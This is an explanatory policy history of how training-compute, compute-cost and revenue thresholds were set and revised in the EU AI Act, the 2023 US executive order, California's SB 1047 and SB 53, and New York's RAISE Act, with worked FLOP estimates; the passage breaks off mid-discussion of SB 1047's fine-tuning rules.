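# Compute and revenue thresholds in frontier AI law: how they were set, fought over and moved, 2023 to 2026

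## How a coverage threshold works

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, most drafters have defined whom these laws cover by setting a coverage threshold, a number based on the computing power used to train a model, the money spent on that computing power, or the developer's yearly revenue. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a coverage threshold, as do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both became law in 2025. So did SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Illinois and the US Congress took up their own bills in 2026. Several of these thresholds changed between a bill's first draft and its final text, and each change affected which companies had to comply.

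Thresholds like these are common in other fields. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users to assess the risks they create for society. That threshold counts people already using a platform, while those in the AI laws mostly measure how a developer made its product, often before anyone has used it.

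### Training compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters step by step as the model processes data, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. A single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, is called a FLOP (short for floating-point operation). Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model.

The total is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, can do 312 trillion operations a second. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. By the same arithmetic, a thousand A100s running at full speed for a year would perform about 10^25, the threshold in the EU's law, and ten thousand would reach about 10^26, the threshold in California's. In practice, chips spend much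 of their time waiting for data, so a training run would need several times as many chips to reach these totals in a year.

Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For a language model a short formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues show where the 6 comes from. Models take in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then runs backward through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

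Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a good worked example because Meta published both inputs. The company's Llama Team gives them in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) as 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, which puts the model in the stricter tier of the EU law, but well under half of California's threshold of 10^26. The formula also holds for GPT-3, a much smaller and older model. Its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens give 3.15 × 10^23, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists it at 3.14 × 10^23. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the first model in its dataset to pass 10^26 was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

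For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token, the formula should count only the active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026) does. This can decide whether a model is covered. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, would need only about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train on as much text as Llama 3.1, which is below even the EU's threshold.

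A second method estimates the total from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the hours they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they reached in practice. Sevilla and colleagues suggest assuming 30 percent for large language models when the share is unknown. The two methods will not agree exactly. Legislators also have to decide which stages of training count, and the EU has detailed guidelines on this. Heim and Koessler think the choice of method matters little, since the compute behind the largest models has been growing about fourfold a year. That is fair for models far from the threshold, but the method could decide whether a model close to it is covered.

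### Why the number has to be known early

Developers choose both inputs to the formula before training starts. A large training run can use tens of thousands of chips and cost many millions of dollars, so companies plan it closely, and Heim and Koessler argue that they have good reason to estimate the compute accurately. A regulator can therefore know before training begins that a model will cross the threshold. No one can test a model's capabilities until it exists, or count its users until it is released.

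The EU built its procedure on this. Recital 112, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the AI Act, gives a developer two weeks to notify the authorities after its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. The recital mentions open-source models in particular, because the safety measures that the law requires may be much harder to take once a developer has put a model's parameters online for anyone to download.

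California's drafters also wanted an early trigger. SB 53 applies to a developer that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring a developer, before it began initial training, to put in place safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down.

Training cost is a less reliable early signal. A developer can budget for compute in advance, but the final bill depends on chip rental prices that year. The previous year's revenue is the most certain figure because it is already in the accounts when training starts, but it doesn't measure anything about the model.

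### What a covered developer has to do

In the EU, the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses to society at large, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, 2025).

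SB 53 has two tiers. The Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53* that every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model before deploying it. Developers must also notify the state of any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also publish a safety framework, a document describing how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the fine of up to $1 million per violation applies to large frontier developers, so a smaller company above the compute threshold has duties under the law but does not face that fine.

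SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring a yearly audit by an independent assessor and setting penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A developer that had spent $90 million on training compute would have faced a penalty of up to $9 million for a first violation and up to $27 million for a later one.

### The choices behind a threshold

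Suppose a start-up has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It paid $90 million for the compute and took in $50 million in revenue last year. Whether a frontier AI law covers this company depends on a few drafting decisions.

The most basic choice is what to measure. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP easily covers the start-up, but a compute-cost threshold of $100 million misses it by $10 million, and a revenue threshold of $500 million misses it by a factor of ten. The reach of each measure also changes differently over time. Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10^26 run cost about $70 million in 2024, assuming what they call a rather optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. At that price, the start-up's run would have cost $140 million, above the compute-cost threshold. But the computation that a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, and at that pace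 the same run would cost $90 million about sixteen months later. A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes cheaper to reach each year and covers smaller companies, while a fixed compute-cost threshold exempts increasingly large models.

Drafters can also combine measures, either in a joint test, which covers only developers who meet every condition, or in an alternative test, which covers anyone who meets at least one. The RAISE Act, as New York's governor signed it in December 2025, had a joint test. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* describes its main definition as more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in compute cost. The start-up meets the first condition but not the second, so it is not covered. It would be covered if the definition said "or" instead of "and". Adding a condition to a joint test can only shrink the group of covered developers, while adding one to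 an alternative test can only enlarge it. A bill's sponsor can therefore narrow the group a great deal without changing the compute figure.

| Rule | Where it appears | Is the start-up covered? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, stricter tier | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | SB 53, frontier developer | Yes |
| More than $100 million in compute cost | For comparison | No |
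| 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute cost | RAISE Act as signed in 2025 | No |
| 10^26 FLOP or $100 million in compute cost | For comparison | Yes |
| 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | SB 53, large frontier developer | No |
| 10^26 FLOP or $500 million in revenue | For comparison | Yes |

The EU's rule is an unusual alternative test. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model belongs in the stricter tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. A model under 10^25 FLOP can therefore still fall into the stricter tier. In making its decision, the Commission can consider factors such as the number of users or the model's access to tools, as it explains in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

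A threshold can apply to a single model or to a whole company. Suppose the start-up had also spent $20 million training earlier, smaller models. Its total spending on training would be $110 million, enough to be covered by a company-wide rule, but a rule on the cost of any one model would still leave it out because its most expensive model cost $90 million. Company-wide tests also need a rule for corporate groups, since a large firm could otherwise avoid them by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with little revenue of its own. SB 53 adds in the revenue of affiliates, and the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. If a company with $600 million in revenue had controlled the start-up throughout last year, the start-up would be a large frontier developer even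 though its model was the same.

Drafters must also decide who can change the threshold later. If it is fixed in the statute, only a new law can change it. A threshold set in money can instead rise with inflation. A compute-cost threshold of $88 million would cover the start-up today, but after one year of 3 percent inflation it would be about $90.6 million, and an identical $90 million run would fall below it. The legislature can also let an agency change the threshold. The AI Act instructs the Commission to amend its thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary, using delegated acts, which change details of an EU law without a new law. California kept the decision with its legislature, and its Department of Technology will only recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027. An agency that controlled a 10^26 threshold could exempt the start-up by raising it to 3 × 10^26.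 Whether an agency should raise or lower a threshold is less obvious. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, which favours a lower threshold, while cheaper chips let companies with fewer resources reach the threshold, which favours a higher one.

The remaining choice is whether crossing the threshold settles a model's status or only creates a presumption that its developer can rebut. Under SB 53, a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, whatever its developer can show about its safety. In the EU, a model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally does not. This leaves room to correct for compute being what Heim and Koessler call a "very crude proxy" for danger, but it makes the rule less certain.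 Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn doubt that compute is the right measure but still want a bright line of some kind, because they expect a qualitative test with several parts to chill innovation. The start-up's model used twenty times the EU's figure, but if the Commission accepted the company's argument that the model posed no systemic risk, the company would have only the lighter duties that apply to every general-purpose AI model.

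## The first thresholds, 2023: 10^26 in Washington and 10^25 in Brussels

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. It set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for AI models. Less than six weeks later, negotiators in Brussels agreed on a threshold of 10^25 for the stricter tier of the EU's AI Act. Three governments had tried to keep binding rules for these models out of the law.

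### The US executive order

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports from two groups. Developers of "dual-use" foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that could also threaten national security, had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's parameters, and how they protected the training process and parameters from attack. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power each had. The section required only reports and did not limit what a company could train or release.

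The secretary was supposed to define which models and clusters had to be reported. Until then, the order supplied its own figures:

- more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations for models in general;
- more than 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA;
- a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster in a single data centre, with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

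A cluster at that threshold would need about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and at full speed it could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. A developer who spent just over a year reaching the same total on ten thousand A100s would have to report the model but not the cluster.

Section 4.2 of the order told the secretary to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The interim definition covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the speed threshold. A foreign customer who used that many operations on a smaller, slower cluster would not have been reported.

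The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained with about three times the compute set by the biological threshold, so a biological model did not have to be especially large by 2023 standards to cross it. The general threshold was above the training compute of every model then in use. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records, and Grok-3 passed the general threshold the following month. On Epoch AI's estimates, no developer released a model above that threshold while the order was in force, although the duty to report also applied to companies that were only planning such a training run.

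It is unclear who proposed these figures. Section 4.2 gives no reason for any of them and credits no one. The nearest published precedent for the general figure is a July 2023 paper on managing the public safety risks of frontier models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the EU negotiations, quotes its suggestion that any foundation model above some amount of compute, "for example 10^26 FLOP", could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The match in timing and number makes it plausible that the order's drafters took the figure from this paper or from people connected with it, but doesn't prove it. Concern about biological weapons may explain the biological figure, since they come first in the order's list of interim red-team tests.

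### The EU's starting point

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, had no compute threshold because it regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, placed strict rules on high-risk ones such as hiring, and left most others alone. The Commission expected the high-risk category to include no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a company that only supplied an underlying model had few obligations beyond cooperating with the maker of the final product.

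ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made this approach harder to defend. Days later, the Council, which represents member state governments, adopted its position. It extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose AI, but a provider could avoid them by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

The European Parliament had more time to react, and on 14 June 2023 it voted to impose duties on developers of every foundation model. They would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, bring in independent experts, and document the risks they could not remove. The committee version of May 2023 also required them to register each model in an EU database before making it available, as Inside Privacy explained. Developers of generative models, which produce text or images, would also have had to publish a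 summary of the copyrighted material in their training data, among other things.

The duties in the Parliament's text did not depend on size, so a start-up with one small foundation model would have had the same duties as OpenAI. The later fight over thresholds was therefore partly about how many companies to exempt from them.

### The search for a dividing line

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate the final text of an EU law in meetings called trilogues. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023 and spoke for the member states. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes the three-tier plan that Spain circulated for the trilogue of 24 October. All foundation models would have transparency duties. "Very capable" models, defined by computing power, would have additional duties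 such as testing by outside red-teamers. Widely used general-purpose systems would form another tier, defined by their number of registered business or retail users. The Decoder, citing Reuters, put the user threshold at 45 million, the number the Digital Services Act uses for large online platforms. Opponents warned that smaller platforms could be just as risky.

The European AI Forum, a network of AI associations, rejected the compute definition in a joint statement with the companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. They argued that training compute had no bearing on a model's risk, that lawmakers would have to keep updating the number, and that developers could easily get around it. They proposed dividing models by openness instead. Every developer would have to document its model and red-team it internally. A developer that also published the model, its risk documentation and a guide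 to responsible use would have no further duties, while closed models would face outside red-teaming and independent audits.

Google objected to every measure then under discussion in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a paper for the negotiators. It accepted that larger models tended to be more capable, but only when the architecture, training algorithm and data stayed the same. It cited Mistral 7B, a small model from the French start-up Mistral, as an example of strong performance at low scale. It also argued that a compute threshold would treat two models with identical training compute alike, even if one had been carefully tested and the other had not.

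The company thought user numbers were no better, because they change over time and nobody knows them until after release. They are also hard to count when other companies build the same model into many products. A few users in critical jobs could do more damage with a model than millions who use it for trivial tasks.

Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars, but it acknowledged that such tests were not yet established. It wanted to develop them through voluntary codes, which would have left the law without a definition of the strongest models in the meantime. Compute was a cruder measure, but the negotiators could write it into the text immediately.

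Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre at Stanford University, proposed that the stricter tier should instead depend on demonstrated impact on society, which could be measured by indicators such as paying customers, downstream applications, users and queries. It wanted a new AI Office within the Commission to set the threshold and be able to change it quickly. It did not suggest a number, and it conceded that lawmakers might need another measure if nobody could measure impact satisfactorily by the time the law took effect.

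The Parliament's lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, were also moving towards a tiered system. In early November they drafted four preliminary criteria with firm thresholds for "high-impact" models, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. In a joint letter of 23 November, DigitalEurope (2023), a technology trade association, and its co-signatories argued that the concept of a "high-impact" model could not be measured.

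### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

By the time of that letter, the tiers were at risk of being dropped. Tech Policy Press reports that at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group on 9 November, member states opposed any regulation of foundation models. Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left the room he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

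France, Germany and Italy then called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper, Reuters reported in the Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) adds that there would be no sanctions at first. The three governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI systems, not in the technology itself, and they wanted the codes to follow principles the G7 had already agreed, as Agence Europe reported. Fortune (2023) explained that the law would still have covered ChatGPT as an application, but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

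This would have made a coverage threshold unnecessary, since there would have been no binding tier. It would also have helped OpenAI and Google as much as any European company. Yet France and Germany, which led the opposition, argued that the proposed rules would hurt domestic developers such as Mistral, according to IAPP.

Mistral and Aleph Alpha both had political weight. Fortune reported that the German government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch, and that Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, was leading Mistral's lobbying. Stanford CRFM recorded that Mistral complained loudly about the cost of compliance. Aleph Alpha's position is less clear. In the October statement it had accepted documentation and internal red-teaming for all foundation models, and outside audits for closed ones, so on paper it was willing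 to accept more than the three governments later wanted to enforce.

European businesses did not all share these companies' interests either. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, wanted requirements on foundation models. Most European firms were likely to use such models, not build their own. *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, put the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million and expected only a few large companies, or start-ups they backed, to develop the most advanced models. If those companies had no duties, the smaller firms that built on their models would bear the burden of making products safe.

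Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that the three governments still opposed the Spanish approach as member states' ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December, less than a week before the final trilogue.

### The December deal

The final trilogue began at 3 pm on Wednesday 6 December. Negotiators resolved the question of foundation models during the first session, which ran for 22 hours, and reached a deal on the whole law shortly before midnight on Friday 8 December. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach had prevailed on these models. The deal kept the codes that France, Germany and Italy had asked for, as a way for developers to show they were complying with binding rules.

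The Parliament had also made concessions. Most of the duties it had wanted for every foundation model now applied only to models with systemic risk, which the negotiators defined by training compute above 10^25. Other general-purpose models had lighter duties on documentation and copyright. Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023) credits the tiers to an earlier Commission proposal and describes them as a compromise between the three governments' opposition and the Parliament's preference for equal duties across all models.

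The practical difference between the proposals is easiest to see by comparing GPT-4 with Mistral 7B.

| Text | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation-model duties | The same duties |
| Spanish plan, October 2023 | Transparency duties and, if "very capable", outside red-teaming | Transparency duties, unless its compute or users put it in a higher tier |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Code of conduct, no sanctions at first | The same code |
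| Deal of December 2023 | Basic duties and systemic-risk duties | Basic duties, with an exemption from some for open-source models |

The open-source exemption made the 10^25 threshold more important. Developers who published their models' parameters under a free licence had to respect copyright law and summarise their training data, but were exempt from the other basic duties. Above 10^25, they had to meet the systemic-risk duties like other developers.

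*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, a hundred-thousandfold range. Training GPT-3 in 2020 had taken about 300 times the lowest figure, while no known model had reached the highest. The paper credits the idea of regulating by compute to the "Center for AI Governance", but it cites only a paper on historical trends in training compute, which is weak evidence of who persuaded the negotiators. It also reports that the Commission guided the compromise through a document that was not public at the time.

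In December 2023 the EU's 10^25 threshold covered very few models. Bird & Bird's *EU reaches deal on AI Act* (2023) listed only GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini, and placed the European models from Aleph Alpha and Mistral below the threshold. The German law professor Philipp Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, gave almost the same list, allowing for "perhaps one or two other models". He relied on a study by The Future Society, a non-profit. These were estimates, since OpenAI and Google had not published the training compute of GPT-4 or Gemini.

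Mistral 7B was almost certainly trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. By the formula that estimates compute from parameters and training tokens, a model with about 7 billion parameters would have needed roughly 240 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 the following year.

Hacker thought the threshold should be ten times lower, at 10^24 FLOP. That would also have covered GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, which he believed already posed safety and cybersecurity risks that developers should not manage alone. He cited an estimate from the same study that compliance would cost about 1 percent of total development costs for models of that size, and argued that Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford this. For open-source models, he recommended a ban on publishing the parameters of highly capable models from around 10^23 FLOP, because users who download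 a model can easily remove its safeguards.

### How the enacted rule works

The final law kept the December structure. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed until someone changes it.

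Under Article 52, a provider can try to rebut the presumption in its notification to the Commission, which is due within two weeks. The provider has to substantiate its argument, and if the Commission rejects it, the model stays in the stricter tier.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares this procedure with those in two other EU laws. A large online platform that disputes its status under the Digital Services Act has to go to court, as Zalando and Amazon did. Under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant technology companies, a company can put its case to the Commission first, as Microsoft did for its search engine Bing and Apple did for iMessage. The AI Act follows the Digital Markets Act on this point, perhaps because lawmakers knew so little about the systemic risks of advanced models.

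The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Under Recital 111, which the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) quotes, a model can present systemic risk through its capabilities or through a significant impact on the EU's internal market "due to its reach". The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria for designation, beginning with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute, for which the Commission can use estimated cost, time or energy as substitutes. The list also includes the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, and its number of registered end users.

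Under one criterion in the annex, the law presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This keeps part of Spain's October plan, which would have given widely used systems a separate tier, but the effect is much weaker. A model that passes 10^25 FLOP enters the stricter tier unless its provider rebuts the presumption, whereas a model with 10,000 business users enters only if the Commission designates it. A popular European model could therefore stay in the lighter tier until the Commission acted.

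The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, and in December 2023 Hacker wanted it to lower the figure this way. The Commission has so far left the figure unchanged. In July 2025 it issued guidelines that interpret the rule, including for companies that modify an existing model, as Pinsent Masons explains. By April 2026, EU governments were among those pressing for an update to the threshold, which Bertuzzi (2026) called outdated in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

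### A proxy for capability, or protection for European developers?

The text of the law supports the view that negotiators chose 10^25 as a proxy for capability. Article 51 treats compute only as a sign of high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate a less compute-intensive model or accept that a more compute-intensive one is harmless. The figure also separated GPT-4, and perhaps Gemini, from nearly every other model of the time. The timing supports the same view, since Spain had proposed a compute-based tier in October, before France, Germany and Italy published their paper, and the July paper that suggested 10^26 came earlier still.

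This reading cannot explain why capability required 10^25 rather than some other figure. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that it is unclear how the lower EU threshold relates to the July paper's "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Hacker looked at the same models and wanted the stricter tier to start at 10^24, while warning that even smaller models could pose significant risks.

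The evidence that the figure was meant to spare European developers is mostly circumstantial. Bird & Bird observed that the threshold favoured the smaller European models and added "intentionally" in brackets, with a question mark, but cited no negotiator or document. France and Germany had openly defended Mistral's interests, so there was certainly a motive. Some supporters of regulation also saw tiers as a way to help smaller competitors. Stanford CRFM quotes Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, as arguing that a tiered approach would let rivals to the major AI companies "emerge without onerous restrictions".

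Two facts count against this explanation for the exact number. Aleph Alpha had publicly rejected a compute threshold in October, so if negotiators chose one for its benefit, they gave it something it had argued against. Still, a company can oppose a threshold and be relieved to fall below it. More importantly, Mistral did not need a figure as high as 10^25 to protect the model it had already released. Mistral 7B would have required about 24 trillion training tokens to reach even 10^24, well over the amount Meta used for Llama 3.1. Of the models Hacker named, all those that escaped because negotiators chose 10^25 over 10^24 were American.

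For Mistral's future models, the higher threshold allowed ten times as much training compute before the stricter duties applied, and a company that hoped to compete with OpenAI would expect its compute to grow quickly. The case for European influence is strongest for the decision to have a lighter tier at all. The Parliament had not proposed one in June, and it became part of the compromise after the three governments objected. The better-supported explanation for the number itself is that negotiators set it just below the most advanced models of December 2023, which did not yet include any from the European developers.

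## California's SB 1047 and the $100 million test, February to September 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, two months after the EU's deal. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Wiener set its coverage threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in President Biden's executive order (Foley & Lardner, 2024). By June he had added a second condition, that the training compute cost more than $100 million. This condition reversed the way the threshold would move over time, although it looked like a clarification.

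### The alternative test, February to May

The original text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, and models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability. A developer who matched a 10^26 model with less compute would therefore have had the same duties.

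The words "in 2024" were confusing, since they could have limited the compute threshold to models trained that year. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) explained in a footnote to its April analysis that they were left over from earlier drafting, and that Wiener had agreed to take them out. By May they were back, in a different place and with a clearer purpose. The version that the Senate passed that month covered two kinds of model:

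- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained with enough compute to match or exceed the expected performance of a 10^26 model from 2024.

The second rule would have become stricter as algorithms improved. If the compute needed to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations halved every year, a developer could match it by 2026 with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and the bill would have covered the new model too. The drawback was uncertainty, because a developer below 10^26 would have had to predict benchmark results before training began.

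On 8 February 2024, the law firm Akin Gump wrote in *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* that a model at the 10^26 threshold would cost over $100 million to train. At that point, no developer's duties depended on the cost.

### The joint test of 5 June

The $100 million test was already in the official version of 5 June, the first Assembly version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy lists that day's changes as "author's amendments", so Wiener made them himself, almost two weeks before the bill's first Assembly hearing. The July version, which came out after a later committee vote, kept the same test. Commentators have dated the test differently. Foley & Lardner quoted it from the bill "as amended on July 3", and Orrick's *California Looks to Regulate Cutting-Edge Frontier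 AI Models* (2024) also quoted it in July.

To meet the new definition, a model had to use more than 10^26 operations, and that compute had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Wiener also deleted the rule on models with similar performance.

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described the June amendments as an attempt to balance regulation against compliance costs, and quoted Wiener as saying the bill would focus on "the well-resourced developers of the largest and most powerful frontier models". The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, wrote that industry lobbyists and false claims about the bill had pushed Wiener into the changes. Neither account identifies a company or trade association that asked for the $100 million figure. Industry pressure is a plausible explanation, but the origin of the number is unknown.

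The amendment exempted developers who could match the expected performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations while using less compute, and developers who used more than 10^26 operations but spent less than $100 million on them. No developer fit either description yet, because the most advanced models of the time used roughly a tenth of the threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The change would have helped companies that built models of that standard a few years later, when they had become cheap, but not the largest developers, whose next models were likely to cost well over $100 million.

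This is why thezvi, a blogger who supported the bill, considered the 10^26 figure "effectively" dead. The old rule became stronger over time, while the new one became weaker. thezvi still hoped the practical loss would be small, because a developer spending only $100 million in 2026 would probably be behind someone who had already trained a bigger model, and could have used the bill's "limited duty exemption" anyway. That exemption let a developer avoid most of its duties by certifying that its model would be no more capable than one already known to be safe.

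The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, called the exemption a catch-22 because a developer had to judge a model's capabilities before training it but could only test them afterwards. The Assembly committee removed the exemption at its hearing on 18 June. It also thought that a bill based on the riskiness of models above a certain size should not exempt some of them. From then on, the threshold alone decided which developers had duties, because those above it could no longer claim an exemption by arguing that their models were harmless.

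### How the cost test would have moved

The effect of the $100 million condition depends on the price of renting an AI chip for an hour. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about the rate that Meta reported for the Nvidia H100 chips that trained Llama 3.1. The time needed for 10^26 operations is then:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

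At about $1.44 per chip-hour, 69 million chip-hours cost $100 million. If the price is higher, a model's training cost reaches $100 million before the model reaches 10^26 operations, and the compute figure decides whether the bill covers it. If the price is lower, the model passes 10^26 operations first, and its developer can keep training without being covered until the cost reaches $100 million.

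| Price of a chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Compute needed for coverage |
|---|---|---|
| $2.88 | $200 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $0.72 | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 |
| $0.36 | $25 million | 4 × 10^26 |

Faster chips have the same effect as cheaper ones. If a new chip rents for the same price but works twice as fast, each operation costs half as much, and the threshold, measured in operations, doubles.

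Prices in 2024 were already near the point where the $100 million cost condition, rather than the compute threshold, would determine whether the bill applied. thezvi reported that in the months before the amendment, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had estimated the cost of 10^26 operations at $70 million, or $110 million on older A100 chips. At $110 million the threshold was still 10^26, but at $70 million a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

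The result also depends on how efficiently a developer uses its chips. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million, at a rental price of $1.80 an hour per chip, implies that each chip performs about 7 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At the slower rate used in the table, the cost is $125 million for the same rental price. A developer that used its chips inefficiently could therefore be covered while a more efficient competitor with an equally large model was not.

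Wiener's use of cloud market prices put companies that owned their data centres on the same footing as those that rented. An owner pays no rent, and its accountants could otherwise have spread the cost of the chips over several years and many projects. Wiener's text had referred to prices at "the time of training", but the June committee amendments fixed the price at the start of training, so a fall in prices halfway through a long run would not have changed a model's status. The test counted only the cost of compute for the model, so a company could have spent far more than $100 million on salaries, data and experiments without being covered.

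From 1 January 2026 the $100 million threshold was to rise each year with California's consumer price index, even though the price of computation was falling. This would have further raised the amount of compute needed to reach the threshold. If the computation available per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, the price of a chip-hour would fall from $1.44 to $0.36 in a little over four years. With inflation of 3 percent, four annual adjustments would raise the threshold to about $112.6 million, enough to buy 4.5 × 10^26 operations at the lower price instead of 4 × 10^26. A model with four times the original compute figure could then have been exempt.

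### Fine-tuning and the power to change the figures

The bill also needed a rule for companies that start from someone else's model. Under the February text, any modified copy of a model was a "derivative", regardless of how much extra training it had, and most of the responsibility stayed with the original developer. Thezvi worried that a company that published its model could be liable for a very different model someone else built from it.

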